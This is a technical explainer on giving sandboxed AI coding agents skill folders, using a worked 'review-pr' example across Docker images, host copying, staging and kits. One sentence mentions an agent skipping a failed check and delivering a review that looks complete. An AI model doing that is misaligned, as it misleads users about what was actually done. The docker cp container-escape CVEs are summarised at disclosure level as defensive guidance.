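# Giving a sandboxed AI agent a skill without baking it into the image or copying it from the host

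## What a skill is and why a sandboxed agent cannot see it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, running commands and reading their results. The program that runs this loop and finds the agent's tools is called the harness. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent reads when a task calls for it. People commonly run agents in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine, so that a mistaken or malicious command cannot harm the host, the machine that started the sandbox. Users keep their skills on the host, usually in a hidden folder under their home directory, and the agent cannot see them there because the sandbox is designed to block access to the host's files. People usually build the skill into the sandbox beforehand or copy it from the host, but there are other ways to provide it.

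Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 with *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* and made it an open standard that December. A day later, in *Agent Skills*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) called it "deliciously tiny" and also heavily under-specified, and noted that OpenAI had added skills to the documentation of Codex, its coding agent. The standard defines what goes inside a skill folder but leaves open where the folder lives, an omission that matters a good deal for a sandboxed agent.

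### The parts of a skill and how they load

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires a skill to have only one file, SKILL.md. The file starts with front matter, which is a set of labelled fields between two lines of dashes, followed by ordinary written instructions. The `name` and `description` fields are required. The name can have up to 64 lowercase letters, digits and hyphens, and must match the folder's name. The description covers what the skill does and when the agent should use it, in up to 1,024 characters. An optional `compatibility` field can list what the skill needs from its environment. Authors can also add scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates in separate folders.

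Take a skill called review-pr, which holds one team's way of reviewing a pull request (a proposed change to shared code):

```
review-pr/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/
│   └── check-changes.sh
└── references/
    └── review-rules.md
```

Its SKILL.md begins like this:

```
---
name: review-pr
description: Reviews a pull request against the team's rules. Use when asked to review a PR.
compatibility: Requires jq
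---
```

The body tells the agent to run `check-changes.sh`, which goes through a list of changed files and prints the ones that need a closer look. The list is in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and the script reads it with jq, a command-line program for reading JSON.

A harness loads such a folder in three stages. At startup, it gives the model only each skill's name and description, which take roughly 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the model judges that a skill fits the task, the harness loads the full body, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. Supporting files are loaded last, one at a time, when the task needs them.

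Anthropic illustrates the sequence with a skill for PDF documents. Claude runs a shell command to read the skill's SKILL.md, then opens a second file, `forms.md`, because the task involves filling in a form. The skill also contains a Python script that extracts a PDF's form fields, and Claude can run it without reading either the script or the PDF. So the model may never read a script's text, but the script must be on the disk of the machine where the agent's commands run.

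Even in the first stage, Codex limits the initial list of skills to about 2% of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, according to OpenAI's Codex documentation, *Agent Skills*. Codex shortens descriptions when the list grows too long, and it may leave out some skills if the collection is very large. A skill can therefore be in the right folder and still be missing from the list the model gets.

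### What the sandbox separates from the host

Docker's *Isolation layers* describes how Docker Sandboxes runs each agent in a microVM, a lightweight virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. Processes inside the microVM cannot reach the host's processes, or its files outside the directories that the user shares. Containers that the agent starts run on a separate Docker Engine. TCP connections, which carry ordinary web traffic, leave through a proxy on the host that permits only approved destinations. The proxy also adds API keys to outgoing requests so that the keys can stay outside the microVM.

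A sandboxed agent can usually see the project directory. Docker's `sbx run` command shares the current directory with the sandbox unless the user names another, so a skill committed to the project comes in with the code. Personal skills are left out because, as Docker explains, settings and other files under `~/.claude` stay on the host, though the user can share skills separately through Docker's own store. Cloud sessions can't see personal skills either. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, a scheduled cloud task that invokes a skill stored only in the user's local `~/.claude/skills` reports it as not found, because every run starts as a fresh session in the cloud.

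A missing skill doesn't always produce that error message. The Agent Skills guide for people who build harnesses recommends omitting the skills list when a scan finds nothing, since an empty list would confuse the model. This is sensible, but it leaves an agent without review-pr with no indication that the team has rules for reviews. The agent will review the pull request in its own way, and the user may notice only from the result.

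An agent can also miss a skill because of its path. `~` stands for the home directory of the account running the program, so `~/.claude/skills` refers to one directory on the host and another in the sandbox. In *Docker Sandbox + Claude*, a post on Docker's forum, a user describes sharing the host's `~/.claude` folder with a sandbox and finding that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still ignored it. The files were in the sandbox, but Claude Code looked elsewhere because the sandbox's HOME variable pointed to a different user directory.

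Symbolic links, small files that redirect a program to another path, do not solve this. Claude Code and Codex both follow them on an ordinary machine, so a developer can link a project's review-pr folder to a personal copy. Inside a Docker sandbox, that link leads outside the shared directory, so the agent cannot follow it.

### Where the harness runs, and where it looks

How a skill goes missing depends on where the harness runs. Chase (2026), in *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes*, distinguishes an agent that runs inside the sandbox from one that runs elsewhere and uses the sandbox as a tool. (Chase writes for LangChain, which makes software for building agents, and means full containers and virtual machines, not lighter restrictions on a single process.)

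The first kind, an in-box agent, behaves much as it would on a laptop. Its harness scans fixed paths, the discovery directories, in the file system around it, which is now the sandbox's. Docker's *Share agent skills* lists the personal directories of several coding agents. Each has a counterpart in a Docker sandbox, where the home directory is `/home/agent`, so Claude Code's folder there is `/home/agent/.claude/skills`:

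| Agent | Personal skills directory |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Code | `~/.claude/skills` |
| Codex | `~/.agents/skills` |
| Cursor | `~/.cursor/skills` |
| Copilot | `~/.copilot/skills` |
| Droid | `~/.factory/skills` |

Skills can also be stored in project directories. Claude Code scans `.claude/skills` in the directory where it starts and in each parent up to the root of the repository, and Codex does the same with `.agents/skills`. Codex also reads `/etc/codex/skills`, whose skills are available to every user of a machine or container.

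With so many directories, two skills can easily share a name, and harnesses handle the conflict differently. In Claude Code, a personal skill overrides the project's, according to Anthropic's documentation, while Codex keeps both. The Agent Skills guide nevertheless calls it a universal convention that the project's skill overrides the personal one. Suppose the repository already contains a skill named review-pr and someone delivers another with the same name to the sandbox's home directory. Claude Code would use the new skill, a harness that follows the guide would use the repository's, and Codex would show both.

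A harness outside the sandbox has no reason to scan the sandbox's home directory. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is such a harness. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in at the model's request. The evaluator lists the paths of skill folders in the evaluation's code. The `skill()` tool, described in AISI's *Standard Tools*, copies those folders into the sandbox and tells the model which skills it has. The tool requires a sandbox because it needs a file system to copy the folders into. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for developers, has a similar feature that can load skills from a local folder or a Git repository.

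The copying step is easy to overlook because the first two stages of loading can succeed without it. A harness running outside the sandbox, on the user's own laptop, could read `~/.claude/skills` directly and pass review-pr's description and instructions to the model. The model would then send the command to run `check-changes.sh` into the sandbox, where that file doesn't exist. An outside harness can therefore skip copying for a skill made only of instructions, but someone must still materialise a skill with scripts, that is, write its files to the sandbox's disk.

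Both arrangements are in wide use. Running the harness inside the sandbox mirrors local development, and Chase considers network delay on every call the main drawback of keeping it outside. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's hosted agents began with everything in one container and how its engineers later moved the harness out, partly to keep credentials away from code that Claude writes. The median wait for a first response fell by roughly 60%, because the model no longer had to wait for a container before starting.

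Chase quotes Nuno Campos of Witan Labs, who points out that no part of an agent running inside the box can have more privileges than its shell. For skills, this seems more important than speed. If the harness in the box is allowed to download review-pr from a server, any command the model writes can contact that server too.

### Images, tags, digests and mounts

A sandbox starts from a container image, a packaged file system that holds the operating system's files and the installed programs, including the harness of an in-box agent. Build tools assemble an image from layers, each recording the files that one build step added, changed or removed. A registry is a server that stores images and supplies them by name.

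An image's name usually ends in a tag. In `node:22-bookworm-slim`, which OpenAI uses in a sandbox example, the tag is the part after the colon. The publisher can attach the same tag to a newer image, so two people who request it a month apart may receive different files. A digest always identifies the same content because it is a hash, a short string computed from the content itself. For skills on public websites, the guidance at specification.website is to compute a SHA-256 hash of the file's raw bytes and recompute it after every change. Pinning a skill or an image means naming an exact version, most strictly by its digest.

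Git also has both movable and fixed names. A branch such as `main` points to its newest commit, while a full commit hash identifies one state of the files. Docker documents a loader for skills on GitHub that translates a branch or tag into a commit hash and caches the hash for five minutes. After that, the loader checks again, so a push to the repository can change what the next load delivers.

A bind mount makes a directory on the host appear at a path inside the sandbox. It copies nothing, so both sides work on the same files and an edit on one side shows up on the other. The mount can be read-only. In clone mode, Docker's sandboxes give the agent a read-only mount of the repository and a private copy to work on. The agent can still read everything under a read-only mount, including a Git-ignored file of passwords.

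### A skill can arrive without its program

Suppose review-pr is in the right directory. The harness lists it, and the model loads the instructions and runs `check-changes.sh`, but the script stops because the sandbox has no jq. The image `node:22-bookworm-slim`, for example, does not include it. MOSAIC's *Worker-Specific Errors*, a troubleshooting page for a machine-learning platform, records the same failure in a training script that halts at line 78 with "jq: command not found". According to the page, Python's package installer does not help because jq is a system program, not a Python package.

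The `compatibility` field doesn't prevent this. One example in Agent Skills reads "Requires git, docker, jq, and access to the internet", but the field is only text, and nothing in the standard installs what it names. The model may not see the field either, because most harnesses that load skills through a dedicated tool strip the front matter first, according to the maintainers' guide. Codex accepts an extra file listing the tools a skill depends on, though OpenAI's example lists a server for outside tools, not a program like jq.

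What happens next depends on the agent and the sandbox. In Docker's sandboxes, the agent has administrator rights and could install jq if the network rules let it reach a package server. It might also rewrite the check in another language, or skip it and deliver a review that looks complete. So two runs with identical copies of review-pr can go differently, and copying the folder more carefully won't prevent this.

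Anyone choosing how to deliver review-pr can ask four questions of each method. Committing the skill to the project's own repository, the simplest case, already gives varied answers:

1. Where do the bytes come from? Here, from the repository, together with the code under review.
2. When do they become fixed? If the sandbox makes its own clone, the delivered version is the commit that it checks out. With a writable mount of the project they never become fixed, because an edit on the host takes effect inside.
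3. Who can change them afterwards? Anyone who can push to the repository can change what later sandboxes receive. The agent can change the skill too: its own copy in a clone, or the host's files through a writable mount.
4. What must someone open to let them in? Nothing beyond the project directory, which the agent needs anyway. A skill from a website would need a network route, and one from the user's home directory would need a further mount or a copy.

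## Building the skill into the image or copying it from the host

Baking a skill means putting its folder into the image when the image is built, so every sandbox started from that image contains it. Host copying means copying the skill's files from the host's disk to a place where a sandbox can read them. The methods differ in whether the copy becomes part of the image, not in where the files come from, since a build can also read from the host's disk. Anyone who pulls an image with the skill baked in gets the skill on any machine, while a host copy stays on the machine where it was made.

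### Baking review-pr into an image

A Dockerfile is a text file that lists the steps for building an image. This one adds jq and review-pr to an image that already contains Claude Code:

```
FROM docker/sandbox-templates:claude-code

# check-changes.sh reads its list of files with jq
USER root
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y jq

USER agent
COPY --chown=agent review-pr /home/agent/.claude/skills/review-pr
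```

The opening lines start from a Docker-supplied image, switch to root, and install system packages, as in Docker's *Templates*. The file then switches to `agent`, the account the sandbox uses. Docker's *Base images for sandbox workloads* warns that installers running as root put files under `/root/`, where the agent can't use them. The last line copies the whole folder, including the script, into the directory that Claude Code scans, and makes `agent` the copy's owner.

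*Skills in Sandboxes*, from the sandbox hosting company TensorLake, gives a similar recipe, but it copies only SKILL.md and the `references` folder to `/root/.claude/skills`. Those files are enough for TensorLake's own skill, which has no scripts. The same recipe would leave out review-pr's `check-changes.sh`, and in a Docker sandbox Claude Code would look for the skill in a different home directory.

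The jq line may be redundant, because the Claude Code image already included jq in February 2026, according to Docker's *Configure Claude Code*. Keeping the line adds almost no overhead, and the script will still work if the team later moves to a base image without jq. Baking's clearest advantage over host copying is that it can install the programs a skill needs, while copying delivers only the skill's folder.

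### When baking is worth the trouble

Docker's *Custom templates* recommends a custom image when several people need the same environment, when someone is creating many identical sandboxes, or when the work needs specific tool versions. A service that reviews every pull request in a company meets all three conditions. Its operators can test the harness, jq and review-pr together, then ship them as one image with one digest.

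With the skill in the image, nothing has to be fetched at start either. TensorLake also shows how to install the skill each time a sandbox starts, by running the system's package manager, installing a skills program through npm (the package manager for JavaScript), and then downloading the skill. Any of those downloads can fail, and the agent has to wait for all of them. TensorLake recommends an image for sandboxes that people create often. Once the image is on the machine, the skill also works offline, though the agent still needs a connection to its model unless the model runs locally.

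### What baking costs

If someone corrects one line in `review-rules.md`, they have to rebuild the image, distribute it and start new sandboxes. Existing sandboxes keep the old rules. The rebuild may also change other parts of the image, because `apt-get` installs whatever version of jq the package server offers that day.

The base image can also stop receiving updates. In November, Docker (2026) stopped publishing its older sandbox images for Codex, Cursor and several other agents. The discontinued images can still be downloaded, but a team that added its skills to one of them has no newer version to rebuild from. Docker still rebuilds the Claude Code image used above.

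Optional skills also multiply the number of possible images, since ten of them allow 1,024 different sets. No team will build them all, but each set it does build is another image to rebuild when a shared skill changes. Open Data Hub, an open-source project for AI platforms, avoids this by building every skill in its registry into every image and choosing among them at startup. Open Data Hub's *Skill Installation* explains that the user lists the wanted plugins, which are bundles of skills, in an environment variable. A startup script then disables the others in Claude Code's settings. For OpenCode, another coding agent, it writes a "deny" entry for each unwanted skill. A misspelt plugin name stops the script with an error, which is better than starting the agent without the skill and giving no warning.

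However, the filter only changes which skills the harness offers. A disabled skill's files stay in the image, and an agent with a shell could presumably open them. OpenCode also keeps its skills in one flat directory without plugin names, so two plugins that each contain a review-pr skill would both use the same folder.

The least visible risk of building a skill into the image is leaving secrets in its layers. If a later build step deletes a file, the earlier layer still contains it, and anyone with the image can extract it. TensorLake's recipe clones a Git repository in one step and deletes the clone two steps later, so the image still contains the full clone. This is harmless for a public repository, but a developer cloning a private one might put an access token in the URL. Git would save that URL in the clone's configuration file, so the token would ship with the image.

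Open Data Hub's build for OpenCode clones its registry and deletes the clone in the same step, so the clone is not saved in any image layer. Docker's build tool can also make a secret available to a single step without storing it in the image.

Some people skip the Dockerfile, set up one sandbox by hand and save it as a template, as olegselajev does in *Baking Custom Images for AI Agents*. Saving takes a few seconds and captures the entire root file system, including installed packages, `.bashrc` and everything in `/etc`, but not the project directory. This is convenient, but it is also the easiest way to bake in a secret, since a token typed into `.bashrc` during setup is saved too. In April 2026, a reply in *Docker Sandbox + Claude* recommended a template, made either way, to the user whose sandbox ignored the host's `~/.claude` folder. Docker had no command for importing skills at the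 time.

### Copying a listed folder into each test

Host copying works best for a skill that is still changing. The user has written and tried review-pr on a laptop, and may not have committed the latest edit. Copying delivers that exact version without a build or a registry. The copying program can also inspect or alter the files on the way. Three tools differ in how they handle the details.

For Inspect's `skill()` tool, the evaluator's list of folders looks like this, in an example from AISI adapted for review-pr:

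```
SKILLS_DIR = Path(__file__).parent / "skills"

skill_tool = skill([SKILLS_DIR / "review-pr"])
```

`__file__` is the path of the evaluation's own source file, so the skill is stored beside the evaluation and one repository can hold both. An evaluation consists of samples (individual test cases), and each sample's sandbox gets its own copy of the skill. If the agent in one sample edits its copy of review-pr, agents in other sandboxes still have the original.

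The explicit list keeps out any skill in the evaluator's home directory that nobody listed, which might otherwise raise or lower a model's score. The evaluator chooses the sandbox's image separately, in a configuration file, and that image has to include jq. The two methods work well together here because the image supplies programs that rarely change and the copy supplies the skill under test.

### Docker's import command

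Docker (2026) introduced `sbx skills import` in July with version 0.37.0 of Docker Sandboxes. The command, which Docker still labels experimental, copies skills from the host into a store that sandboxes share. Docker lists six directories that it checks, in this order:

1. `~/.agents/skills` (Codex and Devin)
2. `~/.claude/skills` (Claude Code)
3. `~/.config/opencode/skills` (OpenCode)
4. `~/.copilot/skills` (Copilot)
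5. `~/.cursor/skills` (Cursor)
6. `~/.factory/skills` (Droid)

All the copies go into the same store. If two directories contain a folder with the same name, the command imports the first and warns about the other. Suppose a user tried Codex and left an old `review-pr` skill in `~/.agents/skills`, then kept improving the one in `~/.claude/skills`. The command imports the old one, so Claude Code uses an older version in the sandbox than on the host. The `--dry-run` option shows what the command would import without copying anything.

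Many developers keep their skills in a Git repository and link them into `~/.claude/skills`. The import follows these top-level symbolic links and copies the folders they point to, but it skips every link inside a skill. If `references/review-rules.md` is a link to the team's handbook, review-pr will be copied without its rules, although SKILL.md still contains the instruction to read them. Docker advises replacing such links with ordinary files before importing. Skipping them is probably the safer default, since a link inside a downloaded skill could point to a private key.

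An import replaces the whole folder, so a file that the user has deleted from the original disappears from the copy too. The command prompts for confirmation before replacing anything, unless the user adds `--force`. The copy doesn't change until the user runs the command again. If an import overwrites a skill that the user had installed from a Git repository, Docker's update command no longer refreshes that skill.

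### Docker Agent's automatic staging

Docker Agent is Docker's program for running agents that users define in a configuration file. When it starts an agent in a local sandbox, it automatically copies the host's skills into a separate directory on the host, a step known as staging, and mounts that directory in the sandbox. Docker's *Sandbox Mode* calls the result an "auto-kit", which is unrelated to the kits that users apply when they create a sandbox.

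The design makes more sense next to the problems it had to solve. Docker's *kit* (2026), which documents the staging code as of May, gives four constraints:

| Constraint | What the staging does about it |
| --- | --- |
| The sandbox's home directory has no connection to the host's | Copies personal skills into the staged directory and gives the skill loader its location in an environment variable |
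| A sandbox can mount directories but not single files | Puts separate files, such as an `AGENTS.md` from the user's home directory, in the staged directory |
| Host files may contain secrets | Redacts the secrets that it recognises in every copied text file |
| The sandbox can't reach other files on the host, such as skills in a folder above the project | Searches for them on the host before the sandbox starts, and copies what it finds |

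The redaction step uses a tool called portcullis to replace text in the copy that matches common formats for API keys and tokens. Docker describes the detection as best-effort and warns that it may miss new or disguised formats. Redaction also applies only to staged files. Docker Agent doesn't stage a project directory's own `AGENTS.md`, because the project mount already makes it available in the sandbox, so the agent reads any secrets in that file unredacted.

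Redaction can also break a skill. If `check-changes.sh` contained a dummy test key that looked real enough, portcullis would replace it, and the script might fail in the sandbox while still working on the host. Before launch, Docker Agent prints a summary that marks every redacted file, which can help trace the failure.

The staged directory includes a manifest that lists its contents. Docker Agent leaves the original host paths out of the manifest so that nothing in the sandbox can use it to map the host's file system. This protection is only partial, because the sandbox mounts the staged directory at the same path as on the host. On a Mac, that path runs through the user's home folder, so it normally reveals the account name.

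Docker Agent follows a link to a file if the target is inside the same skill folder, and skips links to directories or to anything outside the folder. It also reads only within the skill folder, so a program can't get outside content into the copy by replacing a file with an outside link partway through. Docker Agent therefore copies the whole of a skill that contains internal links to files, while `sbx skills import` leaves part of it out.

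The final mount is read-only, so the agent can't rewrite its own instructions. Any changes could otherwise persist into later runs, because Docker Agent reuses the staged directory the next time the user starts that agent. Docker Agent assembles each new version in a temporary directory and then swaps in the complete copy, so simultaneous launches never use a partial one.

Unlike Inspect, Docker Agent takes every skill it finds in the host's usual directories unless the user turns staging off with `--no-kit`. This is convenient for someone working alone, but a user with many personal skills, some written for a previous client, should read the launch summary. Docker Agent's cloud runs don't upload any of the staged files.

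### Is a mounted copy still a copy?

Docker Agent copies a skill from the host into a staged directory, then mounts that directory read-only. If someone edits `~/.claude/skills/review-pr` while the sandbox is running, the staged copy doesn't change until Docker Agent stages the skill again. Open Data Hub documents a direct mount, in which the user attaches a folder of skills to a container read-only, so an edit on the host appears inside the running container.

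By that test the staged skill is a copy, and the mount is only the way it gets into the sandbox. Docker's developers make the same distinction. Their code doesn't stage files that the project mount already shows, because that would put a "stale, redacted copy" beside the live one. A direct mount can't go stale, and nobody can redact it without changing the user's own file. Imported skills are also copies by this test, since the sandbox mounts Docker's store rather than the folder the skills came from.

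The distinction between direct and staged mounts matters when a read-only mount fails. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes versions 0.35.0 to 0.38.0 that let code in the sandbox write to some host directories the user had mounted read-only. With a staged mount, such a flaw exposes a copy that the user can delete and make again, rather than the original skills.

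### Flaws in docker cp

A user can also copy a skill by hand with `docker cp`, which copies files between the host and a container in either direction. The command has a long record of security flaws, because a program with the host's privileges has to work on files that the container controls.

*CVE-2018-15664* (Sarai, May 2019) disclosed a race condition that affected every version of Docker then available. Docker worked out where a path inside the container led, then opened the file a moment later. In that gap, a process in the container could replace part of the path with a symbolic link, which Docker would follow on the host as root. An attacker could therefore read or overwrite any file on the host. Sarai's test succeeded in fewer than 1% of its attempts to read a file, but about ten seconds of trying was enough. Overwriting a file took very few attempts.

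Docker had not released a fix on the day the flaw was disclosed, though Sarai had proposed a patch. The Linux distribution openSUSE added a patch to its Docker package in June (openSUSE, 2019). Red Hat closed *CVE-2018-15664 docker* (2019) in July, once corrected packages were out. NVD's *CVE-2018-15664*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes the flaw to Docker copying files without freezing the file system or confining the operation with chroot, a Unix mechanism that makes one directory the root of everything a process can see.

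Docker adopted chroot. A helper process made the container's file system its root before touching any files, so a link could lead only to other places in the container. This fixed one vulnerability but introduced another, CVE-2019-14271, which Unit 42 (2019), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls more severe. The helper loaded some shared code libraries after entering the container's file system, so they now came from the container, but it still ran as root on the host. A malicious image could supply its own version of a library and take over the host when a user copied files out. The flaw was found because a user couldn't copy files out of an image that lacked those libraries. Docker fixed it in version 19.03.1 by loading the libraries before the helper enters the container.

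Red Hat's *CVE-2026-41567* describes a more recent mistake of this kind, which occurred when copying files into a container, the direction that delivers a skill. When a user uploaded a compressed archive, Docker unpacked it by running programs from the container's own file system with root access to the host. The flaw affected Docker Engine versions before 29.5.1, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41567* (2026). That release also fixed a race condition in which `docker cp` could create empty files anywhere on the host, according to GCVE (2026). Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41766* explains that Docker now creates those files through a handle that refuses any link leading out of the container, even one that appears after the check.

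In August, Imperva's *CopyEscape* described a flaw in `docker cp` and its Docker Sandboxes equivalent, `sbx cp`. When someone copied files out of a container, an attacker could use the flaw to write to the host with that person's permissions. MITRE's *CVE-2026-17106* (2026) lists Docker Engine 29.7.0 and Docker Sandboxes 0.38.0 as the first fixed versions, but Imperva recommends Engine 29.7.2 or later because the first fix caused other problems. In November, Docker fixed `sbx cp` again, this time for links in mounted directories that pointed elsewhere on the host.

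Most of these attacks need a hostile process running during the copy. Someone who delivers review-pr by hand can avoid those by copying it before the agent starts, and Imperva suggests stopping a container before copying anything out of it. Stopping the container would not have helped with the decompression flaw or the library flaw, because the image itself could contain the dangerous files. For those, the user needs a current version of Docker and an image from someone they trust.

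## Packages applied when the sandbox is created

A declaration is a file that lists what the sandbox should contain. A program outside the sandbox reads the file and puts everything in place when it creates the sandbox, so a colleague who wants the same sandbox doesn't have to repeat the steps of baking in or copying a skill. For review-pr, one declaration can cover the skill's folder, jq and access to any website the script needs.

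Docker calls such a package a kit. Docker's *Kits* distinguishes between workloads, which supply the base environment and the command that starts the agent, and mixins, which add tools or settings to a workload. Docker already publishes a workload for Claude Code, so delivering review-pr requires only a mixin.

### A kit with review-pr and jq

Docker recommends version 3 of the kit format, which needs Docker Sandboxes 0.45 or later. A version 3 kit has a descriptor, which is a settings file in the YAML text format, and usually a Dockerfile with the same name. The kit below follows the pattern in Docker's *Build a tool mixin*, a tutorial that packages Claude Code itself this way:

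```
review-kit/
├── review-kit.yaml
├── review-kit.dockerfile
└── review-pr/
    ├── SKILL.md
    ├── references/
    │   └── review-rules.md
    └── scripts/
        └── check-changes.sh
```

The descriptor, `review-kit.yaml`, is short:

```
# syntax=docker/sandbox-kit:3
schemaVersion: "3"
kind: mixin
displayName: PR review
description: The team's review-pr skill, with jq
provides: ["review-pr@1.0.0"]
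```

The Dockerfile adds the files:

```
FROM scratch
COPY --from=ghcr.io/jqlang/jq:1.8.1 /jq /usr/local/bin/jq
COPY --chown=1000:1000 review-pr /home/agent/.claude/skills/review-pr
```

`scratch` is an empty image, so the kit contains only what the next two lines add. The first copies jq, a single self-contained program, from the jq project's image. The second copies the skill into Claude Code's personal skills directory and sets its owner by number, because an empty image has no list of accounts to look up `agent` in. Docker's sandboxes expect that account to have user ID 1000.

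The user then starts Claude Code with the kit:

```
sbx run claude --kit ./review-kit
```

Docker Sandboxes builds the mixin, adds its files to the workload and launches Claude Code as usual. If a second kit also provides `review-pr`, Docker Sandboxes rejects the combination. This is safer than `sbx skills import`, which only warns.

A version 3 kit is a container image, so this method is close to baking the skill into the sandbox's image. But the mixin's image holds only the skill and jq, and Docker Sandboxes joins it to a workload when it creates the sandbox. A team with ten optional skills can publish ten mixins and let each user pick, without building an image for each combination. The team can also move to a newer Claude Code without rebuilding the skill, provided the mixin's programs are compatible with the new workload's operating system and processor.

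Correcting a line in `review-rules.md` still requires a new build and, normally, a new sandbox, because an existing sandbox keeps the kits it started with. Since version 0.51.0, according to Docker, a user who forgot to include a version 3 kit can use `sbx kit add` to install its files in an existing version 3 sandbox while preserving the agent's changes to the file system.

Kits also work in Docker Agent's cloud runs, where copying skills from the host doesn't. These runs start with an empty remote workspace and can't use the skills on the user's machine, so Docker tells users to put the files they need in a workload kit. Some kits that need credentials cause problems in cloud runs, but review-kit doesn't need any.

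### The skill no longer has to go in the workspace

Docker's *Kit examples*, an older page, includes a kit that puts a skill for reviewing Dockerfiles in the `.claude/skills` folder of the workspace, the project directory the agent works on. The page gives this placement as a rule for all kits, on the grounds that sandboxes don't pick up the user's personal agent settings from the host.

The reason never really supported the rule. It explains why a skill in the host's `~/.claude` is missing from the sandbox, but a kit doesn't need the host's files because it includes its own. Even that first version of the format had a `files/home` folder, whose contents Docker Sandboxes copied to `/home/agent`.

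The rule is now out of date. Docker explains in its reference for the `sbx skills` command that the agent's skills directory stays writable "so kits can install skills beside" those from Docker's shared store. The documentation for version 2 kits still puts a Claude Code project skill in the workspace, but that is where project skills belong.

In an ordinary Docker sandbox, the workspace is the user's real project folder on the host, mounted so that the agent can write to it. A version 2 kit that places review-pr there adds the skill to the user's repository, and Docker Sandboxes overwrites any files already at the same paths. Git would then list the skill among the uncommitted changes, and someone might commit it by mistake. In clone mode, the skill goes into the sandbox's private copy instead.

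Installing the skill in the sandbox's home directory avoids all this, though in Claude Code the kit's review-pr would then override the repository's own version.

Two kinds of mount can hide a skill in the home directory. If the user creates the sandbox with `--skills=readwrite`, Docker Sandboxes mounts the shared store over the agent's whole skills directory, which would hide the kit's copy. A workload may also mount its own storage over part of the home directory when it starts. Docker advises kit authors to place files there with a lifecycle hook, a setup step that runs in the new sandbox, because the mount would hide files from the Dockerfile. Running `sbx exec` with `ls /home/agent/.claude/skills` shows whether review-pr is present.

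### What happens in what order

Version 2 kits remain in use and make the installation steps easier to see. Docker added the format in Docker Sandboxes 0.36 and still supports it, but version 2 kits cannot be combined with version 3 kits. Since 3 November 2026, built-in names such as `claude` have referred to version 3 kits, so version 2 mixins no longer work with `sbx run claude`.

A version 2 kit has a file called `spec.yaml` and an optional `files` folder. To deliver review-pr, the author would put the skill under `files/home/.claude/skills` and add an install command for jq:

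```
schemaVersion: "2"
kind: mixin
name: review-kit

setup:
  install:
    - command: "apt-get update && apt-get install -y jq"
```

Docker Sandboxes applies a version 2 kit in this order:

1. It sets the network permissions and environment variables.
2. It copies the contents of `files/home` to `/home/agent`.
3. It runs the install commands.
4. It writes any files whose text the author put directly in `spec.yaml`.
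5. It registers the startup commands, which run every time the sandbox starts.
6. It copies the contents of `files/workspace` to the project, once the project is ready.

The order matters if an install command uses one of the kit's own files. For example, a command could run `check-changes.sh` as a test if the skill is in `files/home`, but it would fail if the skill is in `files/workspace`, because those files are copied after the install commands run.

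A file written from text in `spec.yaml` gets mode 0644 by default, so the agent can read it but not run it as a program. An author who delivers `check-changes.sh` this way has to set its mode to 0755.

Startup commands are a poor way to deliver a skill. Docker Sandboxes launches the agent without waiting for them to finish, and some agents look for skills only when a session starts. If a startup command downloads review-pr, Claude Code might scan the directory a few seconds before the skill arrives. The command also runs at every restart, so it must work when the skill is already present. It could also fetch a newer version each time.

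Version 3 moves much of this work from the creation of the sandbox to the building of the kit:

| Task | Version 2 | Version 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a skill to the home directory | `files/home` | `COPY` in the Dockerfile |
| Install jq | Install command, run in each new sandbox | Dockerfile step, run when someone builds the kit |
| Run a step that depends on the sandbox | Install command | Lifecycle install hook |
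| Open a domain | `permissions.network` | Network-policy capability |
| Supply a credential | `credentials` | Credential capability |

With the version 2 kit, every new sandbox has to get jq from a package server, and might get a different jq from the previous sandbox. The version 3 kit uses a published image that already contains jq, so everyone who uses that image gets the same program.

### Domains and credentials

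So far, review-pr works on a list of changed files that it already has. Suppose the team extends `check-changes.sh` to fetch that list from GitHub. The script then needs a network route and a way to log in, and the kit has to declare them separately. Adding this to the descriptor would do it:

```
capabilities:
  - type: com.docker.sandbox/network-policy@1
    config:
      runtime:
        allow:
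          - api.github.com:443
  - type: com.docker.sandbox/credential@1
    config:
      service: github
      phase: runtime
      apiKey:
        name: GITHUB_TOKEN
        proxyManaged: true
        inject:
          - domain: api.github.com
            header: Authorization
            format: "Bearer %s"
```

The first capability lets the sandbox connect to GitHub's API. The second lets it use a token that the user has stored on the host as `github`. Inside the sandbox, `GITHUB_TOKEN` contains only a placeholder. When the script sends a request to the API, the proxy on the host puts the real token in the `Authorization` header. The user has to store the token and approve the kit's use of it.

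The agent therefore can't print the token or send it to another site. It can still do anything on GitHub that the token allows, so the team should create a read-only token.

The first version of the format required much more trust in a kit's author. According to the older edition of Docker's *Kits*, a kit could specify both the environment variable or file on the host where the proxy should read a secret and the domain that should receive it. A malicious kit could therefore name an unrelated secret and its author's own server. Sandbox isolation would not have prevented this, because the proxy read the secret outside the sandbox. Since version 2, a kit still declares which domain receives the credential and in which header, but it can no longer specify where on the host the proxy finds the secret, and the user decides which secret to supply.

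Downloads during a build need no rule in the descriptor. According to Docker's *Build an agent workload*, a Dockerfile uses the build machine's network, while the descriptor's runtime rules apply to the sandbox, so review-kit can include jq without giving the agent access to any new site.

### Loading a kit from somewhere else

Docker Sandboxes can load a kit from a local folder, a ZIP file, a Git repository or a container registry. A folder suits someone who is still editing the skill. With Git, a team can review changes to the kit like any other code. The user can name a commit and a subfolder in the Git reference, but if they name a branch, the contents can change. A registry holds a finished build, so users don't need the source.

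For version 2, Docker also offers signatures, which let a user check who approved a kit and whether its files have changed since. If an administrator requires signatures, Docker Sandboxes rejects unsigned kits and all ZIP kits, because a ZIP kit can't carry a signature that Docker Sandboxes can verify. Unless the administrator names trusted signers, Docker Sandboxes trusts only Docker employees by default, so it would also reject kits from the administrator's own company.

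A signature covers `spec.yaml` and the kit's files, but not what the install commands download. In the version 2 kit above, it would cover review-pr but not jq, which comes from the package server. If an install command fetched the skill from a website, the signature wouldn't cover the skill.

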